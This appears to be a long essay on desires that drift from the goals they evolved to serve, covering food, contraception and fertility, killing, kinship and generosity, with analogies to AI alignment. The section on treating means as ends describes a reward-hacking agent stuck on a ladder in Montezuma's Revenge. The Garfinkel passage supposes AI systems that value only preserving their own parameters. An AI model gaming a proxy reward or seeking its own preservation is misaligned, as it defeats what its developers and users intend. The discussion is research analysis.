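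Tobacco companies owned several large American food makers in the late twentieth century. *US tobacco companies selectively disseminated hyper-palatable foods into the US food system* (Fazzino et al., 2023) compared these food makers' products with those of other companies between 1988 and 2001. Foods from tobacco-owned brands were 80% more likely to combine carbohydrate and salt at levels that encourage overeating, and 29% more likely to combine fat and salt at such levels. By 2018, such foods were common whether or not a tobacco company had owned the brand. This later spread is what competition for sales would produce, though the comparison does not establish what the owners intended.

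Martinez sued 11 food companies, accusing them of deliberately engineering "addictive" products and marketing them to children. A judge dismissed the original complaint in 2025 because it did not link Martinez's illness to particular products. The dispute is partly about whether buying a product is evidence that it benefits the buyer. Sacco criticizes economists who treat the mass marketing of highly addictive goods as a legitimate response to what buyers want. Sacco's reason is that dopamine guides learning and does not measure what is good for a person.

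Governments can change which products are profitable. In 2018 Britain began taxing makers of soft drinks with at least 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres. *Impact of the announcement and implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (Scarborough et al., 2020) found that by early 2019, 15% of drinks were above that level, compared with an expected 49% without the tax. Most of the change came from companies altering their recipes, so it did not rely on consumers resisting sugar.

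### People who act against their own appetites

Unlike a mayfly, which doesn't know that its eggs need water, people can know that smoking causes cancer, want to avoid it, and quit while still craving cigarettes. The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42% in 1965 to about 12% in 2022. Taxes and smoking bans contributed to the decline, but voters and governments supported those measures because they understood the harm.

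Knowledge alone is often not enough to overcome appetite. *Long-term weight-loss maintenance* (Anderson et al., 2001) combined 29 American studies of people who had finished structured weight-loss programmes. Five years later, participants had kept off about 3 kg on average, less than a quarter of what they had lost.

Other methods change the feedback from consumption or the drive to consume. The drug disulfiram discourages drinking by making people ill soon after they drink alcohol, much as nausea-inducing baits teach quolls and crocodiles to avoid toads. It works only while the patient takes it, and a patient who wants to drink can stop taking it. A gene variant common in East Asia causes a similar reaction to alcohol, and people who carry it are much less likely to become alcoholics.

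GLP-1 medicines strengthen satiation by imitating the gut hormone GLP-1. In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults with Overweight or Obesity* (Wilding et al., 2021), 1,961 adults received weekly injections of either semaglutide or a placebo, along with advice on diet and exercise. After 68 weeks, the semaglutide group had lost 14.9% of their weight and the placebo group 2.4%. The drug may also affect the desire for alcohol. In a nine-week trial with 48 problem drinkers (Hendershot et al., 2025), semaglutide reduced craving and the amount people drank on drinking days, but not the number of drinking days.

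Companies sell these medicines to curb an appetite that other companies profit from stimulating. Their effect on appetite lasts about as long as the treatment. A year after stopping both the injections and the advice, some of Wilding's participants had regained two-thirds of the weight they had lost.

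## Sexual desire, contraception and the fall in births

Unlike GLP-1 medicines, which weaken an appetite, contraception leaves sexual desire largely intact but prevents its usual result. It is the most common example of a proxy goal diverging from its target in writing on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend). Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, have both used it. In a passage that Cannell (2023) quotes in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Soares argues that natural selection made people like sex but did not give them the aim of spreading their genes. He says that when people became able to reason about reproduction, they invented condoms instead of starting to have sex for the sake of descendants.

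Data on births can test this argument, but the result depends on the measure. The main measure here is fitness, counted in descendants. The benchmark is sometimes enough children to replace the parents and sometimes the number a person could have raised. Welfare is a separate question, since many people are glad to have small families.

### Which drives contraception affects

At least four drives bear on how many children people have, and contraception affects each one differently.

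| Drive | What satisfies it | Effect of contraception |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual desire | Sex | Cuts the link to reproduction |
| Wish for children | Having as many children as one wants | Leaves the link intact and helps people stop at that number |
| Love of children once born | Their safety and success | None directly, but the drive has no object until there is a child |
| Status | Rank, wealth and respect | Cuts one link, through which high rank brought more sex and so more births |

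Soares's argument fits sexual desire best. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists a similar explanation, "adaptive lag", among evolutionary accounts of small families. On this account, selection never shaped people to choose the best family size, and modern contraception has separated sex from reproduction.

The wish for children and the love of them still depend on real children. But love of children can reduce births, because parents who want the best for each child may stop at two.

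People usually need to understand how a desire leads to an outcome before they can separate the two. Because they know how conception works, they can satisfy sexual desire without conceiving, even though selection favoured the desire because it led to conception. Understanding can also help people resist a desire, as when knowing that smoking causes cancer helps them resist a craving.

### How far births have fallen

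Demographers measure fertility as the number of children an average woman would have at current birth rates. A rich country needs about 2.1 to replace its population without immigration. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) put the world figure at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. According to Space Daily's *More than two-thirds of the world's people...* (2026), 131 of 237 countries and areas, home to about 68% of the world's people, are below 2.1. Chamie (2026) reports in *Historic Low Fertility Rate in the United States* that the United States has reached a record low of 1.6.

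The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick conclude that global fertility is probably below replacement in 2026, for the first time. They put global replacement at about 2.20 children per woman, according to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, because more children die in poor countries. Their fertility estimate is only a few hundredths of a child below that, which is within the margin of error, but they expect the decline to continue.

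Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) includes an abstract by economists who model fertility in 236 countries since 1950. Of the country-specific trends, 219 point downwards and none is levelling off. The fall has been concentrated in poorer countries and among poorer and less educated women, and the economists argue that none of the usual explanations accounts for this. They suggest that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. Because children come in whole numbers, small changes in preferences have large effects. If half of all women have one child fewer, average fertility falls from 1.8 to 1.3. Marginal Revolution adds that birth control may still explain much of the decline after a delay, since it is often harder to get than it appears.

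Abraham's *Global fertility crisis* reports on a United Nations survey of 14 countries in which nearly one in five people expected to have no children or fewer than they would like. For these people, the fall in births reduces welfare as well as fitness. Contraception is not the cause, because a person who wants another child can stop using it. Money, work or the lack of a partner may prevent them from having more children.

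### Status still brings sex, but not children

In many traditional societies, men of high status have more children. In rich countries this link has weakened or reversed. Pérusse (1993), in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, used a representative sample of men in French-speaking Canada to investigate where the link fails.

Status did not predict how many children the men had. Pérusse then estimated each man's *potential fertility*, roughly the number of conceptions his sex life would have produced without contraception. Status accounted for as much as 62% of the variation in this measure. Pérusse concluded that high-status men would have had substantially more children without contraception and monogamy.

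Monogamy limits how many children a man can expect from frequent sex, because a woman can have only about one pregnancy a year. Suppose each sexual encounter has a 2% chance of leading to a birth. A man who has sex 100 times in a year with one partner can expect 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.87 children. If he divides the same 100 encounters equally between two partners, he can expect 2 × (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) = 1.27.

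Pérusse's result suggests that the drive for status still leads men to sex much as it used to, but that the sex no longer leads to more births. However, the 62% is the highest figure Pérusse found, it depends on men describing their sex lives accurately, and it doesn't cover women.

### Whether small families pay off in later generations

A small family could still be good for fitness if it produced richer children who went on to have more children of their own, and this sometimes happened in the past. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* followed three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Among poor, landless families, each additional birth added less to a mother's fitness because fewer of her children survived to adulthood. So parents who limited their families to protect each child's prospects were sometimes following a good cue to fitness.

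Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested whether the cue still works. They took 13,672 people born at a hospital in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929 and used national registers to trace their descendants up to 2009. To combine generations of different ages, they estimated each person's long-term fitness as

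F = Σ r × v,

where the sum runs over all living descendants, r is how closely a descendant is related to the person (0.5 for a child, 0.25 for a grandchild), and v is how many more children that descendant can expect to have. For example, a woman whose children are too old to have more, but whose four grandchildren each expect 1.5, has a long-term fitness of 4 × 0.25 × 1.5 = 1.5.

Growing up in a small family did raise status. Compared with people from families of seven or more children, those from families of one or two did better by 0.33 standard deviations in school marks, 0.96 in university entrance and 0.21 in income. The benefits were largest for families that were already well off, and most persisted, though more weakly, into later generations.

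Smaller families did not raise fitness. Goodman and colleagues found that long-term fitness rose in a straight line with the number of children, with no sign of flattening even among the largest families. If a moderate number of children were best in the long run, fitness would have peaked and then fallen. The people in the study had 1.7 children on average, far below the number that would have left the most descendants. As Collins points out in *Socioeconomic status versus fitness*, investing in fewer, better-prepared children increases fitness only if it eventually produces extra descendants.

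Goodman and colleagues think their result fits anthropologist Hillard Kaplan's theory that selection led people to seek wealth and status and to balance the number of children against these goals, because wealth and status used to predict whether children would survive and reproduce. Now almost all children survive and few people are too poor to have any, but parents still have fewer children for the sake of wealth and status. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* describes why each child also requires more from parents than before. Children no longer produce enough to support themselves, relatives are less often nearby to help, and skilled jobs demand a long education. There is also no obvious point at which a child has enough education, so the drive to invest more in each child may have no natural limit.

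The Swedish families also show that fertility can be low without the contraceptive pill. The youngest people in the study were about 35 when Sweden approved the pill in 1964, so most had already finished having children and had relied on older methods of birth control. This supports Kaplan's theory over an explanation based on the pill alone.

The study covers one generation from one part of Sweden, which has a strong welfare state, and its measure assumes that birth and death rates will stay at their 2009 levels. It can't rule out that wealth would save a family line in some rare disaster that Sweden has not experienced. But the adaptive explanation requires small families to gain a reproductive advantage eventually, and almost a century of records shows no such advantage.

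### Whether selection will raise fertility again

If some people inherit a stronger wish for children, their descendants should become more common and fertility should rise. For example, ten women might have 1.6 children on average: two have none, three have one, three have two, one has three and one has four. The 16 children grew up in families with an average of 2.5 children, because large families contribute more of the next generation. If children inherit a tenth of the difference between 2.5 and 1.6, the next generation will average 1.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.69. If nothing else changes, fertility will pass 2.1 after six generations, or nearly two centuries.

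Collins and Lionel Page built a fuller model in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future* (2019). United Nations forecasts assumed that fertility in rich countries would settle around a long-term average. Collins and Page instead assumed that children partly inherit their parents' fertility. Fertility then tended to rise in their model, and they projected a larger world population than the United Nations did.

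In *Correlations in fertility across generations*, Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014) modelled families passing on ways of life as well. Fertility again rose over time, but could stay low if new ways of life favouring small families kept appearing quickly enough.

Future fertility depends largely on whether selection or cultural change is faster. In the example of the ten women, selection adds 0.09 children per generation. Between 1990 and 2024, about one generation, the world average fell by 1.06, nearly 12 times as much. Some readers of Cannell's essay argued that groups with large families, such as the Amish, will eventually make up most of the world's population. Others replied that children can leave such groups or adopt the habits of the surrounding society. Selection will probably raise fertility if the differences are heritable, but neither model can show that it will outpace cultural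 change.

### Two readings of the same history

Cannell reaches the opposite conclusion to Soares. Cannell argues that selection's designs should be judged by their results, whatever people think about during sex, and that humans outnumber a typical species of great ape by more than 10,000 to one. Cannell also argues that if intelligence tended to break the link between drives and reproduction, there should be traces of other intelligent species that stopped breeding and died out. This second argument is weak, because humans are the only known species of this kind and could not ask the question if they had died out.

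The main objection to the first argument is that selection within a species favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not the species grows. Suppose carriers of a gene always leave 10% more offspring than non-carriers, but the gene reduces everyone's number of offspring as it spreads. When the gene is very rare, non-carriers leave 1.2 offspring each, and the population grows. When nearly everyone carries it, non-carriers leave only 0.8, and carriers leave 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88. The gene spreads to the whole population, so it succeeds by the relative measure, but the population then shrinks by 12% a generation, which is a severe failure by Cannell's measure.

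By the relative measure, most people have far fewer children than they could. A man who wanted to spread his genes could try to father dozens of children through sperm banks with little effort, yet few men are interested. Demand for donors is limited, so not every man could succeed, but men who cared mainly about spreading their genes would compete fiercely to donate. Cannell replies that the exact measure doesn't matter as long as humans have not failed by it. That is a reasonable reply to a worry about extinction, but it doesn't address whether people pursue the target itself.

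The writer Kaj Sotala questions whether evolution ever had a single target. In Sotala's view, selection favoured many particular traits at different times, and fitness is only a measure of how strongly it favoured them. People still pursue most of what those traits made them want, including sex, children, art and the respect of others. Sexual desire alone was never enough for successful reproduction, because a baby dies unless somebody wants to care for it. People have also long limited their families by neglect or infanticide, and foragers raised fewer children than farmers, for whom children were useful workers. Sotala therefore sees contraception as a new way to make a kind of choice that people already made. Sotala also cites a 2022 poll in which only 22% of people had no children and did not want any.

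Infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception, however, because the mother has already borne the burdens and dangers of pregnancy. Contraception lets people avoid having a child with far less hardship, so they can be expected to make that choice more often. Forager women typically bear around five children, about three times the American figure. The gap is smaller for children who survive. Prehistoric populations grew very slowly, so on average only slightly more than two children per woman can have lived to become parents.

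Sotala's account is persuasive about what people want, and the poll and the unmet wish for children both support it. But neither the account nor population growth contradicts Soares's narrower claim that one drive can keep working while its contribution to descendants collapses. Populations grew largely because fewer children died, which love of children and fear of disease helped bring about. Those drives still served reproduction in new conditions, while sexual desire came to contribute much less to it.

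The conclusion also depends on the time span. The 2024 population of 8.2 billion would have supported Cannell. Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024) gives a forecast of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and 10.2 billion in 2100, which would still look like success. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick instead expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, then fall slowly at first and faster later.

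Geruso and Spears (2023) warn that fertility rates now normal in much of the world would shrink the population quickly if they lasted, and that a small population is more vulnerable to extinction. Replacement requires 2.1 children per woman, so at 1.6 each generation is 76% as large as the one before. After ten generations, or about 300 years, 9 billion people would become roughly 600 million, about as many as were alive in 1700. Humans would still vastly outnumber any other ape. Over thousands of years, selection for people who want more children might reverse the decline.

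### When an agent treats a means as an end

Soares's argument needs an account of why pursuing a means should displace the end so thoroughly. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give one for artificial agents, using a model with three states:

1. A waiting state, with a reward of 0. An agent that tries to leave succeeds with probability ε on each step, so the average wait is 1/ε steps.
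2. A means, with a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the end.
3. An end, with a large reward, M. The agent then returns to the waiting state.

The best policy is to keep moving. If M = 20 and ε = 0.01, an average cycle takes 102 steps, with 100 spent waiting, one at the means and one at the end. The true reward per step is then (−1 + 20)/102, or about 0.19.

Now suppose the agent learns from a proxy reward that matches the true reward except that it gives 1 for the means. Cycling yields an average proxy reward of (1 + 20)/102, or about 0.21, per step, while staying at the means yields 1. The agent therefore stays there forever and receives a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

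| Policy | Proxy reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep cycling | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Stay at the means | 1 | −1 |

A much smaller error would have the same effect. If the proxy reward for the means is x, staying is better whenever x > (x + 20)/102, or x > 20/101 (about 0.2). A reward for the means that is 1% of the reward for the end is therefore enough. The agent is this sensitive because the average wait is long. If it were only ten steps, cycling would earn 21/12 = 1.75 proxy reward per step, and an agent that got a reward of 1 for the means would still go on to the end.

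Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make an environment prone to this failure:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Other states lead towards a high reward and the agent can visit them often, but their own reward is well below average.

They prove the result only for the three-state model and leave a general theorem to later work, but they show how the error could arise in practice. Developers often train a system on people's choices, and people choose unpleasant means because they expect good results. A common training method, however, treats each choice as a sign of immediate reward. In the example above, a system trained this way on choices between single steps would value the means at 18.6 points above the waiting state, almost as high as the end, at 19.8.

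A similar error occurred in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that had learned its reward from human feedback and stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Completing the level would have ended the game, and the agent would have received no more proxy reward.

Sex and child-rearing illustrate the model, though Marklund and colleagues do not discuss them. Births are rare in any one life, as visits to the end are in the model, whereas sex is easy to repeat. Before contraception, a fertile couple who kept having sex would usually have a child whether or not they planned one. In the model's terms, they had no reliable way to stay at the means. Contraception gave them one, and selection had never acted on the sex drive under that condition.

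The comparison fails in two ways. Most people also want children for their own sake, so the end has a proxy reward of its own that does not depend on sex. Sexual desire also fades once satisfied, while the agent's reward for staying never declines. Suppose the proxy reward were 1 for the first step of each visit to the means and 0 after that. Staying forever would then earn almost nothing per step, cycling would still earn 0.21, and the agent would go back to pursuing the end.

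## Aversion to killing and care for kin and strangers

Love of children is one of several social drives that resemble what developers want from an AI system more than hunger or lust do. If these drives persist in new environments, human evolution is a more encouraging precedent than the example of contraception suggests.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argues that selection favoured a reluctance to kill because people who attacked others at random often died or became outcasts, much as a developer might penalise violence in training. Killing could also be advantageous, and on high-end estimates the average human ancestor killed about 0.25 people. Yet most people now find it very hard to kill and will give up a lot to avoid it. Garfinkel grades this "maybe" a B- as evidence that rewarding peaceful behaviour would produce peaceful AI systems.

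The grade is not higher because the reluctance to kill gives way when the incentive is strong enough, a small minority of people hardly feel it, and it weakens as the method of killing departs from those available to early humans. People therefore find it easier to kill with a drone strike than with a rock.

Garfinkel also doubts that people's indifference to spreading their genes is bad news. If evolution had produced people who cared only about preserving their genes, we might expect training to produce AI systems that care only about preserving their own parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and such systems would have good reason to behave badly.

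A commenter replied that the example is only a tiny bit reassuring. Many goals fit the same history of selection or training, so one case that turned out fairly well is little evidence about the next. The commenter would expect a similar result from AI only if the systems encountered similar situations and perceived them through similar senses. Garfinkel largely accepted the general point about selection.

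Restraint matters more than fitness here, so the measure is how often people kill. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime put the world homicide rate at 5.8 per 100,000 people in 2021. Over a 70-year life, that is about one killing for every 250 people, compared with one for every four in Garfinkel's high-end figure for ancestors. But the modern figure leaves out war, and police and courts account for some of the difference. Experiments can provide better evidence about the aversion to killing itself.

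### A reaction to the act itself

People might dislike killing because of what happens to the victim, or because acts such as stabbing are unpleasant to perform. *Simulating Murder* (Cushman, Gray and colleagues, 2012) separated these explanations by assigning volunteers to three groups. One group performed five mock attacks, including hitting an assistant's padded shin with a hammer, firing a replica gun in his face and smacking a lifelike doll against a table. A second group watched someone else do this. A third made similar but innocent movements, such as hammering an imaginary nail. The experimenter told everyone beforehand that the actions were harmless.

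The team measured total peripheral resistance, which rises when blood vessels tighten under stress. The table gives the average change from each person's resting level.

| Group | Before the action | After the action |
|---|---|---|
| Performed pretend harm | 75 | 47 |
| Watched pretend harm | 34 | 10 |
| Performed innocent actions | 29 | −28 |

Acting and watching had different effects, which suggests that people were not reacting only to the victim's imagined suffering. The difference was already present while people waited to perform or watch the first attack. However, people who watched reported feeling as bad as people who acted, and the team lost the physiological data of 33 of the 108 volunteers to technical problems.

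One explanation is that children who hit others see them cry and come to find hitting itself unpleasant. How the action feels and looks then becomes a cue for harm. This cue can mislead. People recoil from striking a doll even though it cannot suffer, and Cushman and colleagues warn that signing a torture order or pressing a button to release a bomb may not trigger the aversion.

They also repeat a claim by the military writer Dave Grossman that frontline soldiers often miss visible enemies on purpose. Grossman relied heavily on the US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall's figures for the Second World War, and later historians found no records to support them. So the laboratory evidence for an aversion is stronger than this evidence that the aversion stops soldiers from killing.

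### Killing from another room

In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram ordered volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. *The Effect of Distance on Moral Engagement* recounts that people obeyed less when the victim was physically closer. 65% of volunteers went to the maximum voltage when the victim was in another room, 40% when he was in the same room and 30% when they had to press his hand onto a metal plate.

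Abraham Rutchick and colleagues tested killing more directly in 2017 with a machine that appeared to grind up ladybirds but killed none. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* describes how 317 students each received ten ladybirds and an instruction to kill at least two. Some sat two feet from the machine, and others operated it by video link. The students at a distance chose to kill more, but whether they thought the machine was nearby or across the country made no significant difference. CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017) reports that this surprised Rutchick. The result suggests that people respond to whether the victim seems present rather than to how far away it is.

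A replication by Katz, McManus and colleagues (2026), *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing*, used the same machine with 205 students and gave less clear results. Students in another room killed 4.96 insects beyond the minimum and those beside the machine killed 4.37, a difference that chance could easily explain (P = 0.19). But the remote group felt less bad about it, scoring 5.06 on a nine-point scale of negative feeling, compared with 5.91 for the group beside the machine. Rutchick's team had found a significant difference in killing but not in feeling.

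The two studies had results in the same direction, and the second was too small to rule out a modest effect on killing. Katz and colleagues also found that people who felt less bad killed more. But they asked about feelings only afterwards, so killing more insects may have made people feel less bad. Distance probably makes killing somewhat less unpleasant, but the evidence that it makes people kill more is weaker, and ladybirds are a poor substitute for people.

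### Drone crews

Military drones let a crew kill somebody thousands of miles away. In *Reaper Distance Paradox and Remote Air Operations*, Lee (2019) quotes a British crew member who had killed both from a conventional aircraft and by drone, and who found that "the body's reactions are the same". Drone crews would be expected to feel little if the reluctance to kill depended only on nearness. According to *The Distance Paradox*, weapons that increased physical distance also increased psychological distance for most of history, but a drone's cameras bring the victim back into view.

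Joseph Campo, a US Air Force officer who had flown drones himself, conducted the largest set of interviews, with 111 crew members who had killed by drone. *Not Playing Around*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that about 74% had an emotional reaction to their first strike. More than a fifth felt both good and bad about the same event. Reactions were most common when a strike endangered friendly troops or harmed, or nearly harmed, bystanders or property.

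Two of Campo's results fit poorly with the idea that a clearer view restores the aversion. Crews with high-definition video reacted no differently from crews with poorer video, and following a target for a long time before killing him made no appreciable difference. Even the poorer video may provide enough cues, or the crews may have reacted mainly to what they knew about the strike, such as whether a civilian had died.

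Strong feelings seldom prevented a strike. About 4% of the crew members had opted out of a strike to avoid killing, and half of those tried to hide it from their superiors. C4ISRNET's *RPA crews react emotionally to combat study finds* (2015) reports that Campo also found 22 cases in which crews had permission to fire but held back because they thought the strike was unnecessary or too dangerous to its surroundings. These figures may understate the reluctance to kill, since Campo interviewed only people who had killed, which excluded anyone who never could. There is no comparable figure for soldiers who fight at close range.

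Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is less common among drone crews than among many other troops. Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms*, surveyed 1,084 Air Force drone operators and found that 4.3% met the symptom criteria, compared with 10 to 18% of troops returning from deployment. Nelson, Wilson and Kurina (2022), in *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators*, examined the records of 678,548 soldiers. Doctors had diagnosed PTSD in 3.26% of the drone operators and 6.87% of the others, and the operators' risk was still 34% lower after adjustment for age, combat history and other differences.

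This is weak evidence that killing from a distance is easier, because PTSD also results from danger to oneself, which drone crews mostly avoid, and because many Army operators only carry out surveillance. The question is still open. Army Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026) reports that Congress has ordered a new study of drone crews' mental health.

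Garfinkel's third reservation therefore needs some qualification, because much of the emotional reaction survives a very new method of killing when the killer can see the victim. But distress after a killing does not help the victim, and a developer would care whether the reluctance prevents the killing.

### How people recognise their kin

Care for relatives has a clearer evolutionary explanation than restraint towards strangers. According to a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton set out in the 1960s, selection favours helping a relative when

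r × B > C,

where r is how closely the two are related, B is the benefit to the relative and C is the cost to the helper, both measured in offspring. For full siblings r is 0.5. If help costs one offspring and allows a sibling to raise three more, the helper's side of the sum is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the help pays. For an unrelated person r is roughly 0, and it never does.

Nobody can perceive r directly, so the drive has to use cues. In 2007 the psychologists Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides reported two cues that people appear to use to recognize siblings. One is seeing one's mother care for a newborn. This cue is reliable but available only to older siblings, because a younger child can't have seen an older one's infancy. The other is how long two children lived in the same household.

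Lieberman and colleagues asked people about favours they did for a sibling, their willingness to donate a kidney to that sibling and their disgust at the idea of sex with them. Younger siblings who had lived with an older sibling for longer were both more generous and more disgusted. For older siblings who had seen their mother care for the baby, the time they had lived together made little further difference. The same cues therefore seem to affect two different drives, which would be surprising if people had simply learned a rule against incest.

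Other findings mostly agree. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* found that living together mattered more than genes for how siblings in blended families got on. *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?* (Luo, 2011) reports that among men who had not seen their mother care for a sister, an age gap of less than about three years predicted stronger aversion, which suggests early childhood is especially important. But *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* had mixed results. Time spent living with a sister, but not with a brother, affected women's disgust at inbreeding, even though a woman could conceive only with a brother.

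Cues of this kind can lead people to overlook relatives or to treat unrelated people as kin. *Family ties* points out that someone who identifies siblings through their mother can recognise her other children, but may not recognise a half-sibling their father had with another woman. Siblings who grow up apart also lack the usual cues, which Tooby suggested could explain why some of them feel attracted to each other. The opposite mistake occurs when unrelated children grow up like siblings.

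### Unrelated children who grow up together

In many Israeli kibbutzim (communal farms), children of similar age once lived together in a children's house from infancy. They were mostly unrelated and free to marry each other. In 1971 the sociologist Joseph Shepher examined records of 2,769 marriages among people from kibbutzim and found only 14 between members of the same peer group. None of these couples had spent all of their first six years together.

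The usual explanation for why peers raised together on kibbutzim rarely married each other is that they responded to one another as siblings. The record fits this explanation, but it also fits others, such as the small size of peer groups and the many new partners young people met during military service. When Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai later interviewed 60 adults who had grown up in such groups, few described any aversion and many remembered being attracted to a peer.

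Marriages in Taiwan are a better test because the couple did not choose each other. Some families adopted a baby girl, raised her with their son and married the two when they grew up. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf used household registers from the period of Japanese rule to compare thousands of these marriages with ones in which the bride joined the family as an adult. Couples who had grown up together had fewer children and divorced more often.

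Families who arranged such marriages were often poor, and some treated adopted daughters badly, so early contact may not be the only cause. Wolf's best reply is that the effect was strongest when the girl arrived before the age of about three. Poverty and low status in the household don't obviously explain why her age at arrival should matter so much.

Measured by fitness, these marriages are a harmful divergence compared with ordinary ones, because the rule that prevents inbreeding reduced births between unrelated people. The rule could still be a good one on average. For example, if nine in ten children who shared a household in the past were full siblings and the tenth was unrelated, their average relatedness was 0.45. Caring for the children one grew up with, and later avoiding sex with them, would then usually have increased fitness, so there was little selection for a further test of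 kinship.

### Adoption

People who adopt a stranger's child know they are not related to it, but they usually come to love it anyway. In *Adoptive Parents, Adaptive Parents* (2007), the sociologists Laura Hamilton, Simon Cheng and Brian Powell compared about 13,000 American households with a child in first grade. Adoptive couples gave their children at least as much time, money and attention as couples raising their biological children did. Higher incomes accounted for much of the adoptive couples' advantage.

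Adoptive parents are an unusual group because they wanted a child enough to seek one out and agencies screened them. Stepparents, who often acquire a child through choosing a partner, do worse on average. The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson found that stepparents were far more likely than genetic parents to kill a young child in their care, though these killings were very rare in both groups. So people care for unrelated children most reliably when they also want children.

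The anthropologist Joan Silk found in 1980 that adopters on Pacific islands were usually close relatives of the child, as Hamilton's rule would predict. Modern agencies, by contrast, place children with strangers, who often cannot have children of their own. Such a couple would increase their fitness more by spending the same effort on nieces and nephews. But adoption often greatly benefits both the child and the parents, so the drive to raise children still does what people value it for, even though it no longer produces descendants here.

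### Generosity towards strangers

Economists study generosity with games played for real money. In the dictator game, one person divides a sum with an anonymous stranger who has no say. A purely selfish player would give nothing. In 2011, Christoph Engel combined more than a hundred such experiments and found that people gave away 28% on average, although over a third gave nothing.

In the ultimatum game, the stranger can reject the offer, and then neither player gets anything. People often reject low offers, even though a selfish stranger would accept any positive amount. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran this game in 15 small-scale societies and found average offers ranging from 26 to 58% of the money. Offers tended to be higher where people bought and sold more in markets.

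Some researchers regard generosity towards people the giver will never meet again as a mismatch, because the giver gains nothing from it. On their view, people evolved in small groups where they usually met the same partners again, so generosity brought later favours and a good reputation. They think the same drive still leads people to give in anonymous laboratory games and to tip in restaurants on holiday.

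In 2011 Andrew Delton, Max Krasnow, Cosmides and Tooby showed how selection could produce this result even if people had often met strangers. They simulated agents that could not be sure whether they would meet a partner again. In a simplified version, each act of help costs the giver 1 and benefits the receiver 3. Partners return help but stop after a betrayal, and a lasting relationship has ten rounds. Cooperating throughout earns 10 × (3 − 1) = 20, while cheating at once earns 3 and ends the relationship. Wrongly cheating a lasting partner therefore loses 17, and wrongly helping a one-time partner loses only 1. If p is the chance of meeting again, helping is better when

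17p > 1 − p,

or whenever p exceeds about 6%. An agent that is 90% sure it will never see its partner again should still help. The calculation is the same as for an animal that flees from a faint rustle, with cooperation as the cheap false alarm. It does depend on finding partners who return help. If only half of them do, the threshold rises to about 11%.

In *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?* (2003), the economist Ernst Fehr and Henrich argued that generosity to strangers is not a maladaptation. They pointed out that early humans did meet strangers, sometimes with fatal consequences, and so had reason to tell brief encounters from lasting ones. People in experiments can make this distinction, since they cooperate more when they will meet again or when others will learn what they did. Fehr and Henrich suggested instead that groups with strong norms of cooperation outcompeted other groups,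 and that people then evolved to follow and enforce such norms even when this left them worse off.

Their evidence on adjustment rules out a drive that is equally strong toward strangers and neighbours, but it doesn't rule out Delton's account. A prey animal with a low threshold for fleeing also flees more often from real predators than from the wind, even though it makes many false alarms. A harder problem for the account is that players in a laboratory are told the game is anonymous and happens once. If they fully believed this, p would be zero and helping would bring no return. The account therefore needs a drive that such assurances don't fully switch off, perhaps because nobody in the past could give them credibly.

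The differences among the 15 societies favour a large role for culture, as Fehr and Henrich's account requires. They could also arise if people learn from experience how often cooperation benefits them. Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand tested this in *Habits of Virtue* (2016). Some people played games that usually continued for many rounds, which made cooperation profitable, while others played games that usually ended quickly. In one-shot games afterwards, the first group was more generous to strangers. Their habits therefore carried over to a setting where cooperation was no longer profitable, although an experiment this short cannot settle what selection favoured over thousands of generations.

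Whichever side is right about why the drive evolved, someone who gives money to an anonymous stranger in a laboratory loses it and gains no descendants, while the stranger is better off. A designer who wanted people to be kind would count this as a success, even if the giving began as an error about who might return a favour.

The designer would be less pleased that generosity may fall when people lose the sense that somebody is watching. In 1994 Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues ran a dictator game in which not even the experimenter could tell who had given what, and about two-thirds of people gave nothing. Later experiments found that this anonymity had a smaller effect or none, so it is unclear how much generosity depends on the sense of being watched.

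Nearness is another cue. In *On having very long arms*, Nagel and Waldmann examined how people judge the duty to help when technology lets them act from far away. People thought the duty was stronger if their means of helping was close to the victims, even when they themselves were equally far away. Early humans had to be near someone to help them, so nearness indicated whether help was possible. A bank transfer now works at any distance, but people's sense of duty still partly depends on nearness.

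## Which features the animal and human cases point to

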